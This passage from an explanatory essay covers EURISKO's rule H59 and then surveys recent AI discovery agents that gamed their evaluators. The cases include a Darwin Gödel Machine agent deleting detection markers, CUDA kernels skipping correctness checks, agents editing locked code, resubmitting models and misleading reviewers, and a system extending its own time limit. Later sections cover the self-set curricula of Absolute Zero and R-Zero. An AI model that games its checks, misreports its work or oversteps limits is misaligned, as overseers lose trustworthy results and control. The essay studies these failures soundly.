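Some of its designs depended on quirks in the rules. When a shot hit a ship's crew, the rules cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first such hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

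Another design came from an accident in a simulated battle. A losing fleet had only a lifeboat left, and the enemy missed it round after round. EURISKO made this a policy by including one ship too tiny and agile for any normal opponent to hit. If the battle went badly, that ship could hold the line while the rest withdrew for repairs before the battle resumed. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, the opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

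The organisers changed the rules for 1982, banning repairs among other things. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament. Many of the old designs were now useless or illegal, but some of the program's more general heuristics still held. One was that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. EURISKO won again, this time with a fleet made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour. By Lenat's account, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983.

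Lenat admits that these discoveries were loopholes, of little use to a real navy. But he wanted to win the tournament, and the score was meant to measure winning under the published rules, so the fleets were not a case of self-gaming. If he had wanted advice on building warships, the crew of 101 would have been as worthless as H59's signature. The organisers presumably wanted a contest between plausible fleets, so they had more reason to feel cheated. They changed the rules, which is the usual response to a gamed measure.

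Unlike H59, the fleets were also tested outside EURISKO. EURISKO scored them in its own simulations, which a faulty rule, or one that gamed its score, could in principle have corrupted. But in the tournament they fought human opponents under the organisers' supervision, and a fleet that had won only through corrupted simulations would probably have lost.

### Lenat's morning reviews

Lenat helped EURISKO win at Traveller. By August 1982 the program had spent 1,300 hours of computing time on the game, and Lenat went through the results after about every 12 of those hours. He removed heuristics that he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". At that rate he intervened roughly a hundred times. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%, and added that neither could have won without the other. In his view, the program had come up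 with all the innovative designs, but he had recognised the value of some that it had not identified as valuable and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of its time.

This makes the Traveller work a poor test of how EURISKO would behave unsupervised. Any rule that gamed its score in an obvious way risked deletion the next morning, and one that looked sensible to Lenat could gain Worth for that reason alone. Lenat found H59 only because its score was so high that he went to look. A rule that gave itself less credit might have escaped his notice, so the discovery of H59 doesn't show how many rules gamed their scores.

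### One witness

Lenat's opponents and the organisers witnessed his tournament victories, and his paper cites a report of the 1981 results in a Traveller magazine. Players still discuss the victories, and *eurisko lives*, a thread on a Traveller forum, calls him "infamous" for his computer-generated fleets. Lenat is the only first-hand source for H59, which his paper describes in one paragraph without a date, code or record of the run.

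The names of the heuristics give a rough date for H59. The March 1981 logs list numbered heuristics only up to H15, and Lenat added H61 to H63 for Traveller, apparently that June. If he numbered them in order, H59 appeared between those dates. But the rules that EURISKO writes in those logs have names like H1-42, after the rule they came from, so either the naming changed or somebody renamed H59. The logs do show that the necessary parts existed by March 1981, since EURISKO was already writing variants of its own heuristics, tracking what deserved credit and adjusting Worth.

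Later versions of the stories differ. In Johnson's, H59 searches the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and writes its name in their creator slots. In Lenat's, it adds itself to the discoverers of new conjectures as they appear. H59 takes false credit in both versions, but they would require different safeguards, because in the first it rewrites old records and in the second it only falsifies new ones. The EURISKO entry on LessWrong, an online forum, compares such rules to viruses and adds that the false credit would cause the rule to be used more often. That is plausible, because EURISKO preferred rules with a high Worth, but Lenat doesn't report it.

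Retellings have also exaggerated the story of the self-deleting rule. Richard Forsyth, in a passage Kenyon quotes on his website, describes it as the first machine-made rule that EURISKO erased. Lenat wrote only that it was one of the first, so EURISKO may have erased some useful rules before it.

The recovered program has not yet settled any of this. seveno4, in *EURISKO*, gives instructions for running it in a modern version of Interlisp, the Lisp dialect Lenat used, and White_Flame notes that the Stanford archive also contains files related to Traveller. Neither reports finding H59, H12′, the self-deleting rule or the protected layer. There is also no report of a modern reimplementation reproducing them. Haase rebuilt parts of the program in the 1980s, but he was trying to explain why discovery stalls.

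Rerunning the code might never produce H59, even if Lenat's account is accurate. The program altered its rules at random, Lenat kept editing it by hand, and the Traveller runs were done on Xerox machines rather than on the Stanford computers whose files survive. The protected layer is a better thing to search for because Lenat added it deliberately, so its presence would not depend on chance.

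## Recent discovery agents that gamed their evaluators

Only Lenat witnessed H59, but developers of recent systems have published scores and code changes from similar incidents, and in one case an outsider found the problem first. Most of these systems use a kind of evolution in which a language model rewrites a program, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the better versions become parents of the next generation. People usually set the problem and the system chooses only how to solve it, so the incidents are better evidence about self-gaming than about self-set curricula.

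*The AI Scientist* (2024), which cites AM as a forerunner, describes an early system that chose its own research questions. It thinks up machine-learning studies, runs them, writes papers and has an automated reviewer judge them. It archives the results and could in principle build on them indefinitely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from AI researchers, recounts that the system changed its own time limit and relaunched itself. That broke a limit on its resources. It isn't a clear case of self-gaming, though, because a longer time limit does not by itself fool a reviewer.

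### Markers missing from a log

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) improves a coding agent by having it edit its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one agent, which combined a fixed language model with Python code that gave it tools and instructions. In each round, an agent reads logs of its own performance on a benchmark, proposes an improvement and makes it. If the new version can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents, from which higher-scoring agents are more likely to be selected. The DGM therefore sets its own next programming task, but people set the benchmark. It can't change the language model, the archive or how parents are selected.

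The gaming happened in a side experiment. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when none had run. Zhang and colleagues had the DGM try to eliminate this habit and scored each agent from 0 to 2, averaged over three tasks. A hidden function detected imitations by searching the model's ordinary text for the markers that the agent's code put around real tool calls. An agent could earn one point for having no detected imitations and then a second for using tools every time it called the model.

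Over 150 rounds, the best agent that did not game the evaluator, agent 96, scored 1.67, partly by deleting invented tool results from the text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications because it had removed the markers that the detection function looked for. Its instructions explicitly prohibited this, and the original problem remained.

The developers noticed quickly because the archive keeps every code change, according to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. They had already hidden the scoring function from the agents, and they report more frequent gaming when it was visible, but give no counts. Neither account describes a repair to the detector. Moving the markers into code that the agent couldn't edit would have closed this particular gap.

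Sakana AI, a company that helped build the DGM, also describes the invented test results themselves as reward hacking. This is doubtful because, although the invented results later led the agent to treat its changes as tested, the benchmark still ran its own tests.

The DGM's main result looks sounder. Its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The best agent from that run also scored 28.9% on a second benchmark that had not been used to select it, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. A trick that fooled only the SWE-bench scorer would probably not have raised the second score.

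### Kernels that skipped the work

Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, from February 2025, wrote kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. People supplied the 250 tasks, each a piece of neural-network code from the KernelBench benchmark, and the system could change only its kernels. The score was meant to measure how much faster a kernel ran than the standard software, PyTorch, while still giving the right output. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported a maximum speedup of 381 times and a median of 1.34. They also released about 30,000 kernels.

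A reader with the username main_horse tested some of the kernels written by Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer and discovered that the system had cheated. In a post reproduced on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* page, Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a common trick of this type, in which a kernel does nothing and the evaluator reads a correct answer left in memory by an earlier calculation. Sakana AI apologised, tightened its evaluation code and promised to revise the paper, according to the news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

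The revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), came that September. It reported that a new version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times on the tasks without exploitable flaws. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The flaws were often in the tasks rather than the scoring code. For example, some tasks had outputs that barely changed with the input, so a kernel could pass without doing the full calculation. The researchers built a new benchmark that tests each kernel under several conditions, and the system still achieved speedups of up to 2.5 times on it.

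Other groups have kept finding new exploits. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes agents that saved an answer during the correctness check and reused it during the timed run, and others that moved work outside what the timer measured. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) inspects code before running it and keeps the reference answers isolated. It also tells the agent not to cheat, but its developers don't count that as enforcement, and the DGM's failure to follow its instructions suggests they are right.

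### Loopholes in mathematical verifiers

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves programs that search for mathematical objects, such as a shape with some extreme property. The user chooses the problem and normally writes the verifier, and AlphaEvolve can change only the programs it submits. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and beat several.

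They also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". For instance, some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can check only a finite number of points, so a function that dips below zero between them will pass. In other experiments, the scoring relied on cheap language models whose unreliable answers AlphaEvolve could exploit.

Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, gives another example in a blog post copied in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*. The group wanted polygons in which every vertex is equally far from four others, but their first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Such a tolerance can admit degenerate shapes in which four vertices nearly coincide, so that their distances from any other vertex are almost the same. Tao calls AlphaEvolve "extremely good" at finding such exploits. The remedy was a stricter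 verifier, which takes expertise and time to write.

The mathematicians could check a few results much more rigorously, using proofs. AlphaEvolve found new Kakeya sets, which are sets that contain a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional space with finitely many points. A second AI system proved a formula for the size of such a set, and a third translated one of these proofs into Lean so that a computer could check it. A construction that only exploited a flaw in the scoring code would have failed this check. The proof for four dimensions was too hard to formalise, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

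Other AlphaEvolve users have had similar trouble. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one user said the system had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. By then AlphaEvolve had a critique agent that looked for known loopholes before a run began. The agent caught many, but reward hacks were still common.

A case from August 2026 involved code that was supposed to be off limits. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to decide what a language model should drop from its working memory when it fills up. The researchers set the problem, and the score was meant to measure how well a policy chose what to keep within a fixed memory limit. Some policies kept everything, because the evaluator never checked how much they kept.

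In another run, evolution produced the same kind of cheat by changing locked code. The researchers had marked which part of the program could evolve, but OpenEvolve did not enforce the boundary when the language model submitted its changes as edits. They found the problem with a probe that showed what a policy retained. They discarded the winning program, from iteration 1264, and reported an earlier one from iteration 1073. They add that they can't tell from only one run whether that earlier success was luck.

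### Research agents with a remote scorer

Two projects at Anthropic gave agents much more freedom in how they worked but still assigned the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on the true labels. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached 0.97 in five days, while two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven.

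The agents could not see the true labels and had to send their predictions to a remote scorer, but they still found shortcuts. In the mathematics dataset, the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without learning from the weak model. In the coding dataset, they grouped solutions by which model seemed to have written them and worked out which groups were usually right. They also tried different random seeds and picked the ones that scored best.

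The researchers found that limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. They used the chat dataset for the main search because it was harder to game, and kept the other two to test whether methods transferred. The best method transferred to both. Another top method, tried on a production-scale model, produced an improvement too small to distinguish from noise.

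In a larger follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents developed ways to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as flattering the user. A monitor had to approve each method's exact code before a separate evaluator scored it. After the runs, another monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In 10 it had made training data that imitated the benchmark, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group.

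Resubmitting an unchanged model can raise its best score even if the code has no flaw. If the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten submissions will on average be about 3 points too high. Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run, reached the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 flagged methods.

PostTrainBench ranks agents by how well they can train a given model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that the benchmark's organisers had to re-audit the rankings after agents gamed the submission rules. Some built training data around the test questions, and others submitted a model that somebody else had already trained.

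### How close these cases come to H59

Few recent systems have had as much access to their scoring code as H59 had to EURISKO's:

| System | Access to the scoring | How an exploit could spread |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | Couldn't see the scoring function, but wrote the log it depended on | Later agents copy a parent's code |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Its kernels shared memory with the evaluator | Earlier kernels serve as examples |
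| AlphaEvolve | Submitted programs to the user's verifier | High scorers become parents |
| OpenEvolve cache policies | Could alter code marked as locked | High scorers become parents |
| Anthropic's agents | Sent work to a separate scorer | Agents share findings and code |

Agent 114 is the closest match to H59, because both left the scoring procedure alone and corrupted the information it received. In most of the other cases, the system found an input that a weak evaluator accepted, so locking the scoring code would not have helped. Locking it would have helped with the altered cache program, but not with the other cache policies, which exploited a missing check.

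It is harder to tell whether later generations inherited the exploits. Lenat mentions no descendants of H59, and Zhang and colleagues mention none for agent 114, although its perfect score would have made it a likely parent. AlphaEvolve often starts each new search from the best object found so far, so a bogus object with a high score could become the starting point for later searches. Sakana AI's revised system shows the language model up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, so a kernel with a falsely high measured speed would appear as the best example. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score could take over a whole population this way. Its system uses a second agent to inspect each program and bars any suspected of exploiting the evaluator from becoming parents.

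The cache study offers the best hint that this has happened. Its researchers kept a program from a separate lineage that had preserved the locked code only "by accident", which suggests that the change had persisted in other lineages.

But selection doesn't always make gaming more common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested successive generations of agents that had rewritten their own supporting code. On 38 test cases of a kind not used in selection, later generations gamed the score less often. The researchers couldn't identify which changes were responsible.

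Exploits can also spread from one project to another through shared data. Sakana AI suggested that other developers could train models on its archive of 30,000 kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) screened that archive for gaming before comparing its own kernels with it. For each problem, it checked the fastest kernel first and, if that one failed, moved to the next fastest until one passed.

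The DGM never changed its language model, so a trick survived only in code, and deleting that code would remove it. But when a solver trains on its own rewards, the training can build the trick into the model.

### Why published incidents don't give a rate

Published incidents don't show how often systems game their scores, because they give neither the total number of runs nor the number that involved gaming. Developers rarely report runs in which nothing odd happened, and they can fix an embarrassing loophole without telling anyone. Collections of incidents are even more selective. Dharna and colleagues chose 26 anecdotes because they were surprising and instructive, and mostly left out staged safety tests. Incident databases may also repeat what developers have published. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), for example, covers Anthropic's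 own experiment, so it isn't a second piece of evidence.

The number of known cases also depends on how much companies release, so a company that released nothing would look more reliable than one that released its results. Sakana AI had released the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels, which allowed outsiders to discover that the system had gamed its evaluator.

Chen and colleagues do give a total, and their monitor caught 39 out of 1,601, or 2.4%. If it caught half of the cheating, the true figure would be about 5%, and if it caught a tenth, about 24%. They note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might be harder to catch. *Aligning Autoresearch* estimates what a monitor misses by planting known cheats in agents' records and counting how many the monitor finds, though planted cheats may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

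Another approach is to rescore every result on tests the agent never saw. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* did this for thousands of runs with three leading models. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimisations improved the visible score without improving the hidden one, as did 46.8% on a benchmark of algorithm problems. The share grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures are not comparable with Chen and colleagues' 2.4%, because they include any improvement that failed to carry over to the hidden tests, even when the agent had only overfitted to the visible ones.

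## How Absolute Zero and R-Zero set their own problems

The recent discovery agents mostly worked on problems that people had set, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine the language model never changed. Two systems from 2025, the Absolute Zero Reasoner and R-Zero, write their own problems and train on the results, so the model and its curriculum change together. The Absolute Zero Reasoner checks its answers with Python, while R-Zero relies on a majority vote.

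### One program, three kinds of problem

In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a single language model both proposes and solves the problems. Every problem starts from a program, an input and the program's output for that input. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the program takes a list of numbers and a target, and finds the pairs in the list whose product is the target. Given the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and the target 10, it returns the pair (2, 5).

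Hiding a different part of this gives a different kind of problem:

- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it. Any such input counts, so the list 2, 5 with the target 10 would do.
- **Induction:** the solver sees some inputs and outputs with a short message about the program, and writes a program that fits them.

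For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output, so the proposer doesn't need to know the answer to its own problem. For induction, the proposer takes a program from an earlier problem and writes ten new inputs and a message for the solver. The solver sees five of the input-output pairs and writes a program, which Python tests on the other five. A program that only lists the examples the solver has seen will fail.

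### A problem's way through the loop

Absolute Zero keeps its past problems in a buffer. To fill it, Zhao and colleagues gave the model one trivial example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and prompted it for more until it had four batches' worth of valid problems. They didn't train the model during this stage, and they say it could have started without the example.

Here is how the product-pairs problem would go through the loop as a deduction problem. The solve rate and the batch averages are invented.

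1. The model receives six past problems, drawn at random from the buffer, and instructions to write something different that takes long, multi-step reasoning. It writes the program and the input.
2. Python runs the program, which has to finish without an error and return something. It returns (2, 5).
3. A filter looks for 15 banned modules and functions, such as those for random numbers, the clock and starting other processes. The program uses none.
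4. Python runs the program again to check that the output is the same. It is, so the problem enters the buffer with (2, 5) as its reference answer.
5. The solver attempts the problem eight times. Suppose six attempts are right. The solve rate is 0.75, and the proposer's reward is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.
6. In training, the solver gets 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the proper format and −1 for a badly formatted one. A proposal that had failed the checks would also have cost −1.
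7. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of problem, and divides by the spread. Suppose this batch's deduction proposals averaged 0.35 with a spread of 0.2. The proposal gets a weight of −0.5, so the model becomes slightly less likely to write problems like it. If half of the batch's deduction answers were right and the rest were wrong but well formatted, each right answer gets a weight of +1.

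Both weights adjust the same model. Absolute Zero keeps six separate averages, one for each combination of its two roles and three kinds of problem. It compares an answer with answers to other problems of the same kind, whereas GRPO compares several attempts at one problem.

Absolute Zero checks only that a problem is valid before adding its program to a buffer, regardless of the reward it earned. The program can later serve as an example for the proposer or fill a gap in a batch. A problem that the solver never gets right therefore earns the proposer no reward, but it can still be reused.

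A valid program can still be an odd exercise. Zhao and colleagues show an abduction problem whose comments describe rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list, using "hill-climbing patterns". The code uses only the list's length, so any list of 20 items produces the required output. The solver must work out the number 20, which may be decent practice, but most of the puzzle doesn't affect the answer.

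### The highest reward goes to near-failures

If *s* is the solve rate, the proposer's reward is:

- 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1
- 1 − *s* otherwise

With eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 if the solver succeeds once, 0.5 if it succeeds four times and 0.125 if it succeeds seven times. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems that the solver still gets right at least once. Zhao and colleagues instead write that the most reward goes to "tasks of moderate difficulty, where the solver occasionally succeeds". But a problem solved four times in eight is surely more moderate than one solved once, and it earns much less. Yu and colleagues, who compare the rewards of several such systems, place this one's peak near a solve rate of zero.

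Chance weakens this effect somewhat, because a solver with a one in eight chance of getting a problem right will fail all eight attempts about a third of the time, and the proposer then gets nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is *q*, the proposer's average reward is (1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)⁸. This peaks at about 0.65 when *q* is roughly 0.26, compared with about 0.53 when *q* is one in eight and 0.50 when *q* is one half. So the proposer earns the most on average from problems that the solver gets wrong about three times out of four. More attempts per problem would move the peak towards even harder problems.

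The proposer and solver are partly in conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that the proposer's rewards tended to fall when the solver's rose, and vice versa, a relationship they call "mildly adversarial". Giving the proposer zero reward for unsolvable problems limits the conflict.

During training, the proposed programs became more complex and more varied by several measures, none of which was part of the reward. Some of this complexity was unnecessary, since the solver's own versions of the proposer's programs in induction problems were slightly simpler on average.

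### Results for the Absolute Zero Reasoner

Most of the models tested came from Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Zhao and colleagues used three coding benchmarks and six in mathematics. Their main result is for a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that Alibaba had already specialised in code. Its coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6, and its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although it had practised only on Python puzzles. The mean of the two final averages, 50.4, was 1.8 points higher than that of the best competing model of the same size, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected.

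The two models had different starting points, though. Open-Reasoner-Zero began from the general version of Qwen2.5. When the Absolute Zero Reasoner began from that version too, it scored 46.8, below Open-Reasoner-Zero's 48.6. Open-Reasoner-Zero also did better in mathematics than the code-specialised Absolute Zero Reasoner, with 41.6 against 39.1. These results are good evidence that training on self-set problems can work nearly as well as training on human-chosen ones at this scale, but the claim that it works better depends partly on which model the training started from.

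Larger models gained more. The code-specialised versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained with a method that used human-written mathematics problems. Some scores fell. The general 14-billion-parameter model dropped from 78.0 to 70.7 on HumanEval+, a coding test. Other changes look bigger than they are because the test is short. The headline model rose from 6.7% to 20.0% on AIME 2024 by getting 6 of the 30 questions right instead of 2, with one attempt at each.

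To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhao and colleagues removed some of them and trained the general 7-billion-parameter model again:

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| No training for the proposer role | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No past problems in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
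| No induction problems | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction problems only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

Training the proposer added only 1.4 of the 7 points that the full system gained, while showing it six past problems added 3. Absolute Zero suggests that the past problems help by making new ones more varied, and accepts that proposer training may not be the most critical part for now. Even without its own training, the proposer still changed, because it shared its parameters with a solver that kept learning. Still, most of the improvement in this experiment came without the learnability reward, the part of the system that a proposer can exploit.

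### Ideas that did not help

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues list several changes they tried and abandoned. One was meant to make problems harder over time by requiring new programs to build on old ones. The model often wrote a program that called an old one and returned its result unchanged, which met the requirement without making the problem harder. They suggest using Python to detect such programs and penalising them, but leave that for later work.

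Some programs also contained variables that gave away the answer, particularly in abduction problems. Performance dropped when the researchers used a procedure to strip these variables out, so they left them in. They offer two possible reasons for the drop. The proposer's reward was calculated after the stripping, so it was for a program slightly different from the one the proposer had written. The solver may also learn something from reasoning its way to an answer it has already been given. The reward gives some protection against these leaks, because a problem with an obvious answer has a solve rate of 1 and earns the proposer nothing. It gives less protection when the solver notices the leak only some of the time.

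Removing comments from the programs also hurt performance noticeably. The proposer used comments to explain what its code did, and Zhao and colleagues think these hints made some otherwise impossible problems solvable. So a proposer can adjust a problem's difficulty by changing the hints as well as the problem itself.

The other attempts made less difference:

- Problems that asked what error a program would raise had no noticeable effect.
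- Filling the initial buffer with human-written programs from LeetCode, a site for coding practice, gave a faster start in coding but about the same final level, and worse results in mathematics.
- Extra rewards for complex or varied programs made no significant difference.
- Drawing the example problems from recent ones, instead of evenly from the whole buffer, led to signs of collapse.

The researchers give few numbers for any of these, so the list is more useful as a record of what can go wrong than as a measurement.

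### R-Zero's separate proposer and solver

R-Zero sets mathematics questions in ordinary language, so Python can't mark them. It starts with two copies of a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues train one copy as the proposer and the other as the solver, alternating between the two.

In each round, the proposer first trains for five steps while the solver is frozen, earning rewards that depend on how the solver answers its questions. The proposer then writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the solver answers each one ten times to produce a pseudo-label. The data gate keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers agree with that label. The solver then trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps while the proposer is frozen, earning a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.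 The main results come after three rounds, or 45 solver steps.

The main part of the R-Zero proposer's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of the solver's answers that match the majority answer. This part is highest when exactly half of the answers match. The table compares it with the Absolute Zero Reasoner's reward.

| Solve rate, or share agreeing with the majority | Absolute Zero Reasoner | R-Zero |
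|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Can't occur |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's reward fits the phrase "moderate difficulty" much better, but it measures disagreement among the solver's answers rather than error. The share of answers that match the most common one can't be zero, so a meaningless question that draws ten different answers still earns 0.2, while an easy question that the solver always answers correctly earns nothing. The gate would keep the meaningless question out of the solver's training, since fewer than three answers agree. Huang and colleagues rely on this, because they take very low agreement as a sign that a question is ambiguous or badly posed.

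R-Zero subtracts a penalty for repetition from each question's reward. It compares the wording of the questions in a batch using BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, and groups similar ones. Each question then loses an amount equal to its group's share of the batch. If 32 questions out of 128 resemble one another, each loses 0.25, so a question that would have earned 0.6 earns 0.35. A question unlike any other loses less than 0.01. The reward can't fall below zero, and a question without the required tags gets zero. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* says the penalty encourages only "surface-level diversity within each batch". It would miss a question that repeats an idea in different words, or one that repeats a question from an earlier batch.

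The two systems filter their training problems in nearly opposite ways. The Absolute Zero Reasoner checks that a problem is valid but will train on it at any level of difficulty. R-Zero checks a problem's apparent difficulty but does not directly test whether the question makes sense or the answer is right.

Huang and colleagues also tried R-Zero with one model in both roles, as in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. The single model's mathematics score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and then declined, while the two-model version reached 49.1 after the third. The single model's pseudo-labels were less accurate from the start, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence when a model answers its own questions. If they are right, this overconfidence would matter less in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which checks the solver's answers by running Python code.

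### R-Zero's reported gains

In their ICLR 2026 conference paper, Huang and colleagues report headline gains of 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning for Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters.

The mathematics figure is fairly well supported. On their project page, Huang and colleagues report that the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 42.58 to 49.07 over three rounds, with most of the gain in the first. The main results in the conference paper show a slightly larger rise, from 42.57 to 49.93. The 8-billion-parameter version gained between 5 and 5.5 points, depending on the set of results. Two models from the OctoThinker series, which derives from Llama, gained less, improving by 2 to 3 points.

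The 7.54-point figure for general reasoning comes from the project page, where it is the rise in an overall average that includes the mathematics score. In the conference paper, the score on the three general benchmarks alone rises from 26.34 to 31.15, or 4.8 points. Most of the difference between these gains comes from the model's score before training. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, the untrained model scores 37.38 on the project page and 50.58 in the paper's main results. This 13-point gap is presumably due to how the researchers ran the test. Yu and colleagues, a team that includes several of R-Zero's developers, later measured 51.6, so the higher starting score and the smaller gain are probably more accurate.

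To measure how much training the proposer contributed, Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero with a version whose solver learned from an untrained proposer's questions. The 4-billion-parameter solver's mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 45.0 with the untrained proposer and to 49.9 with the trained one, so proposer training accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it accounted for about a third. Both shares are larger than in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show why.

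The safeguards also improved the scores. In separate tests on the smaller model, removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics average from 49.1 to 45.8. Removing the gate instead lowered it to 47.4 and cut the general average from 31.2 to 26.7, almost to its starting level.

Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero beat the Absolute Zero Reasoner in mathematics on all four models they tried, by 3.5 points on the smaller Qwen3 model but only 1 on the larger. This is weak evidence that R-Zero's method is better, because R-Zero had trained on mathematics questions and the Absolute Zero Reasoner on code, and because R-Zero's developers made the comparison. On general reasoning, the Absolute Zero Reasoner scored higher with the smaller OctoThinker model, 16.0 against R-Zero's 11.1.

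R-Zero also worked as preparation for ordinary training. When the researchers followed each round with training on human-labelled mathematics problems, the smaller Qwen3 model scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on those problems alone.

### What people still supply

Neither system receives a set of problems to solve, but people make many of the other decisions about what it will learn:

| | Absolute Zero Reasoner | R-Zero |
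|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 or OctoThinker |
| Proposer's prompt | Asks for a new program that takes long reasoning to follow | Asks for a competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced school students could solve |
| Task types | Three kinds of Python puzzle | Mathematics questions with a final answer |
| Starting example | One trivial function | None |
| Verifier | Python | Majority vote of ten answers |
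| Filters | No errors, no banned modules, same output twice | Correct format, three to seven answers in agreement |
| Stopping point | 500 steps | 45 solver steps in the main results |

The base model contributes the most. It has already learned to write Python and do mathematics from huge amounts of human writing. In the results above, the same self-training improved a Llama model less than half as much as it improved the general Qwen2.5 model of similar size, which suggests that what the base model has already learned matters a lot.

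The prompts also set much of the curriculum. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's prompt recommends techniques such as recursion and dynamic programming, and calls the result an "I.Q. test". A model that writes convoluted puzzles is therefore partly following its prompt. Its "uh-oh moment" also came while it was devising a puzzle, which is one reason to interpret that passage cautiously. R-Zero's prompt names the branches of mathematics to draw on. When Huang and colleagues dropped the restriction to mathematics, scores barely changed for the smaller Qwen3 model and rose slightly on most tests for the larger one. That instruction may therefore matter less than the rest.

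Absolute Zero checks answers by running Python, which brings in information from outside the model because a program's result doesn't depend on the model's predictions. R-Zero checks answers by a vote, which adds no new information. People supply the rule for counting votes, but the answers come from the model and become less reliable as its questions get harder.

Choosing a good point to stop training also requires outside information. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model reached its best mathematics average at step 45 and had lost 2.5 points by step 60. R-Zero's rewards measure agreement and aren't designed to detect such a decline. Huang and colleagues could see it because they had benchmarks with known answers.

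### What "zero data" means

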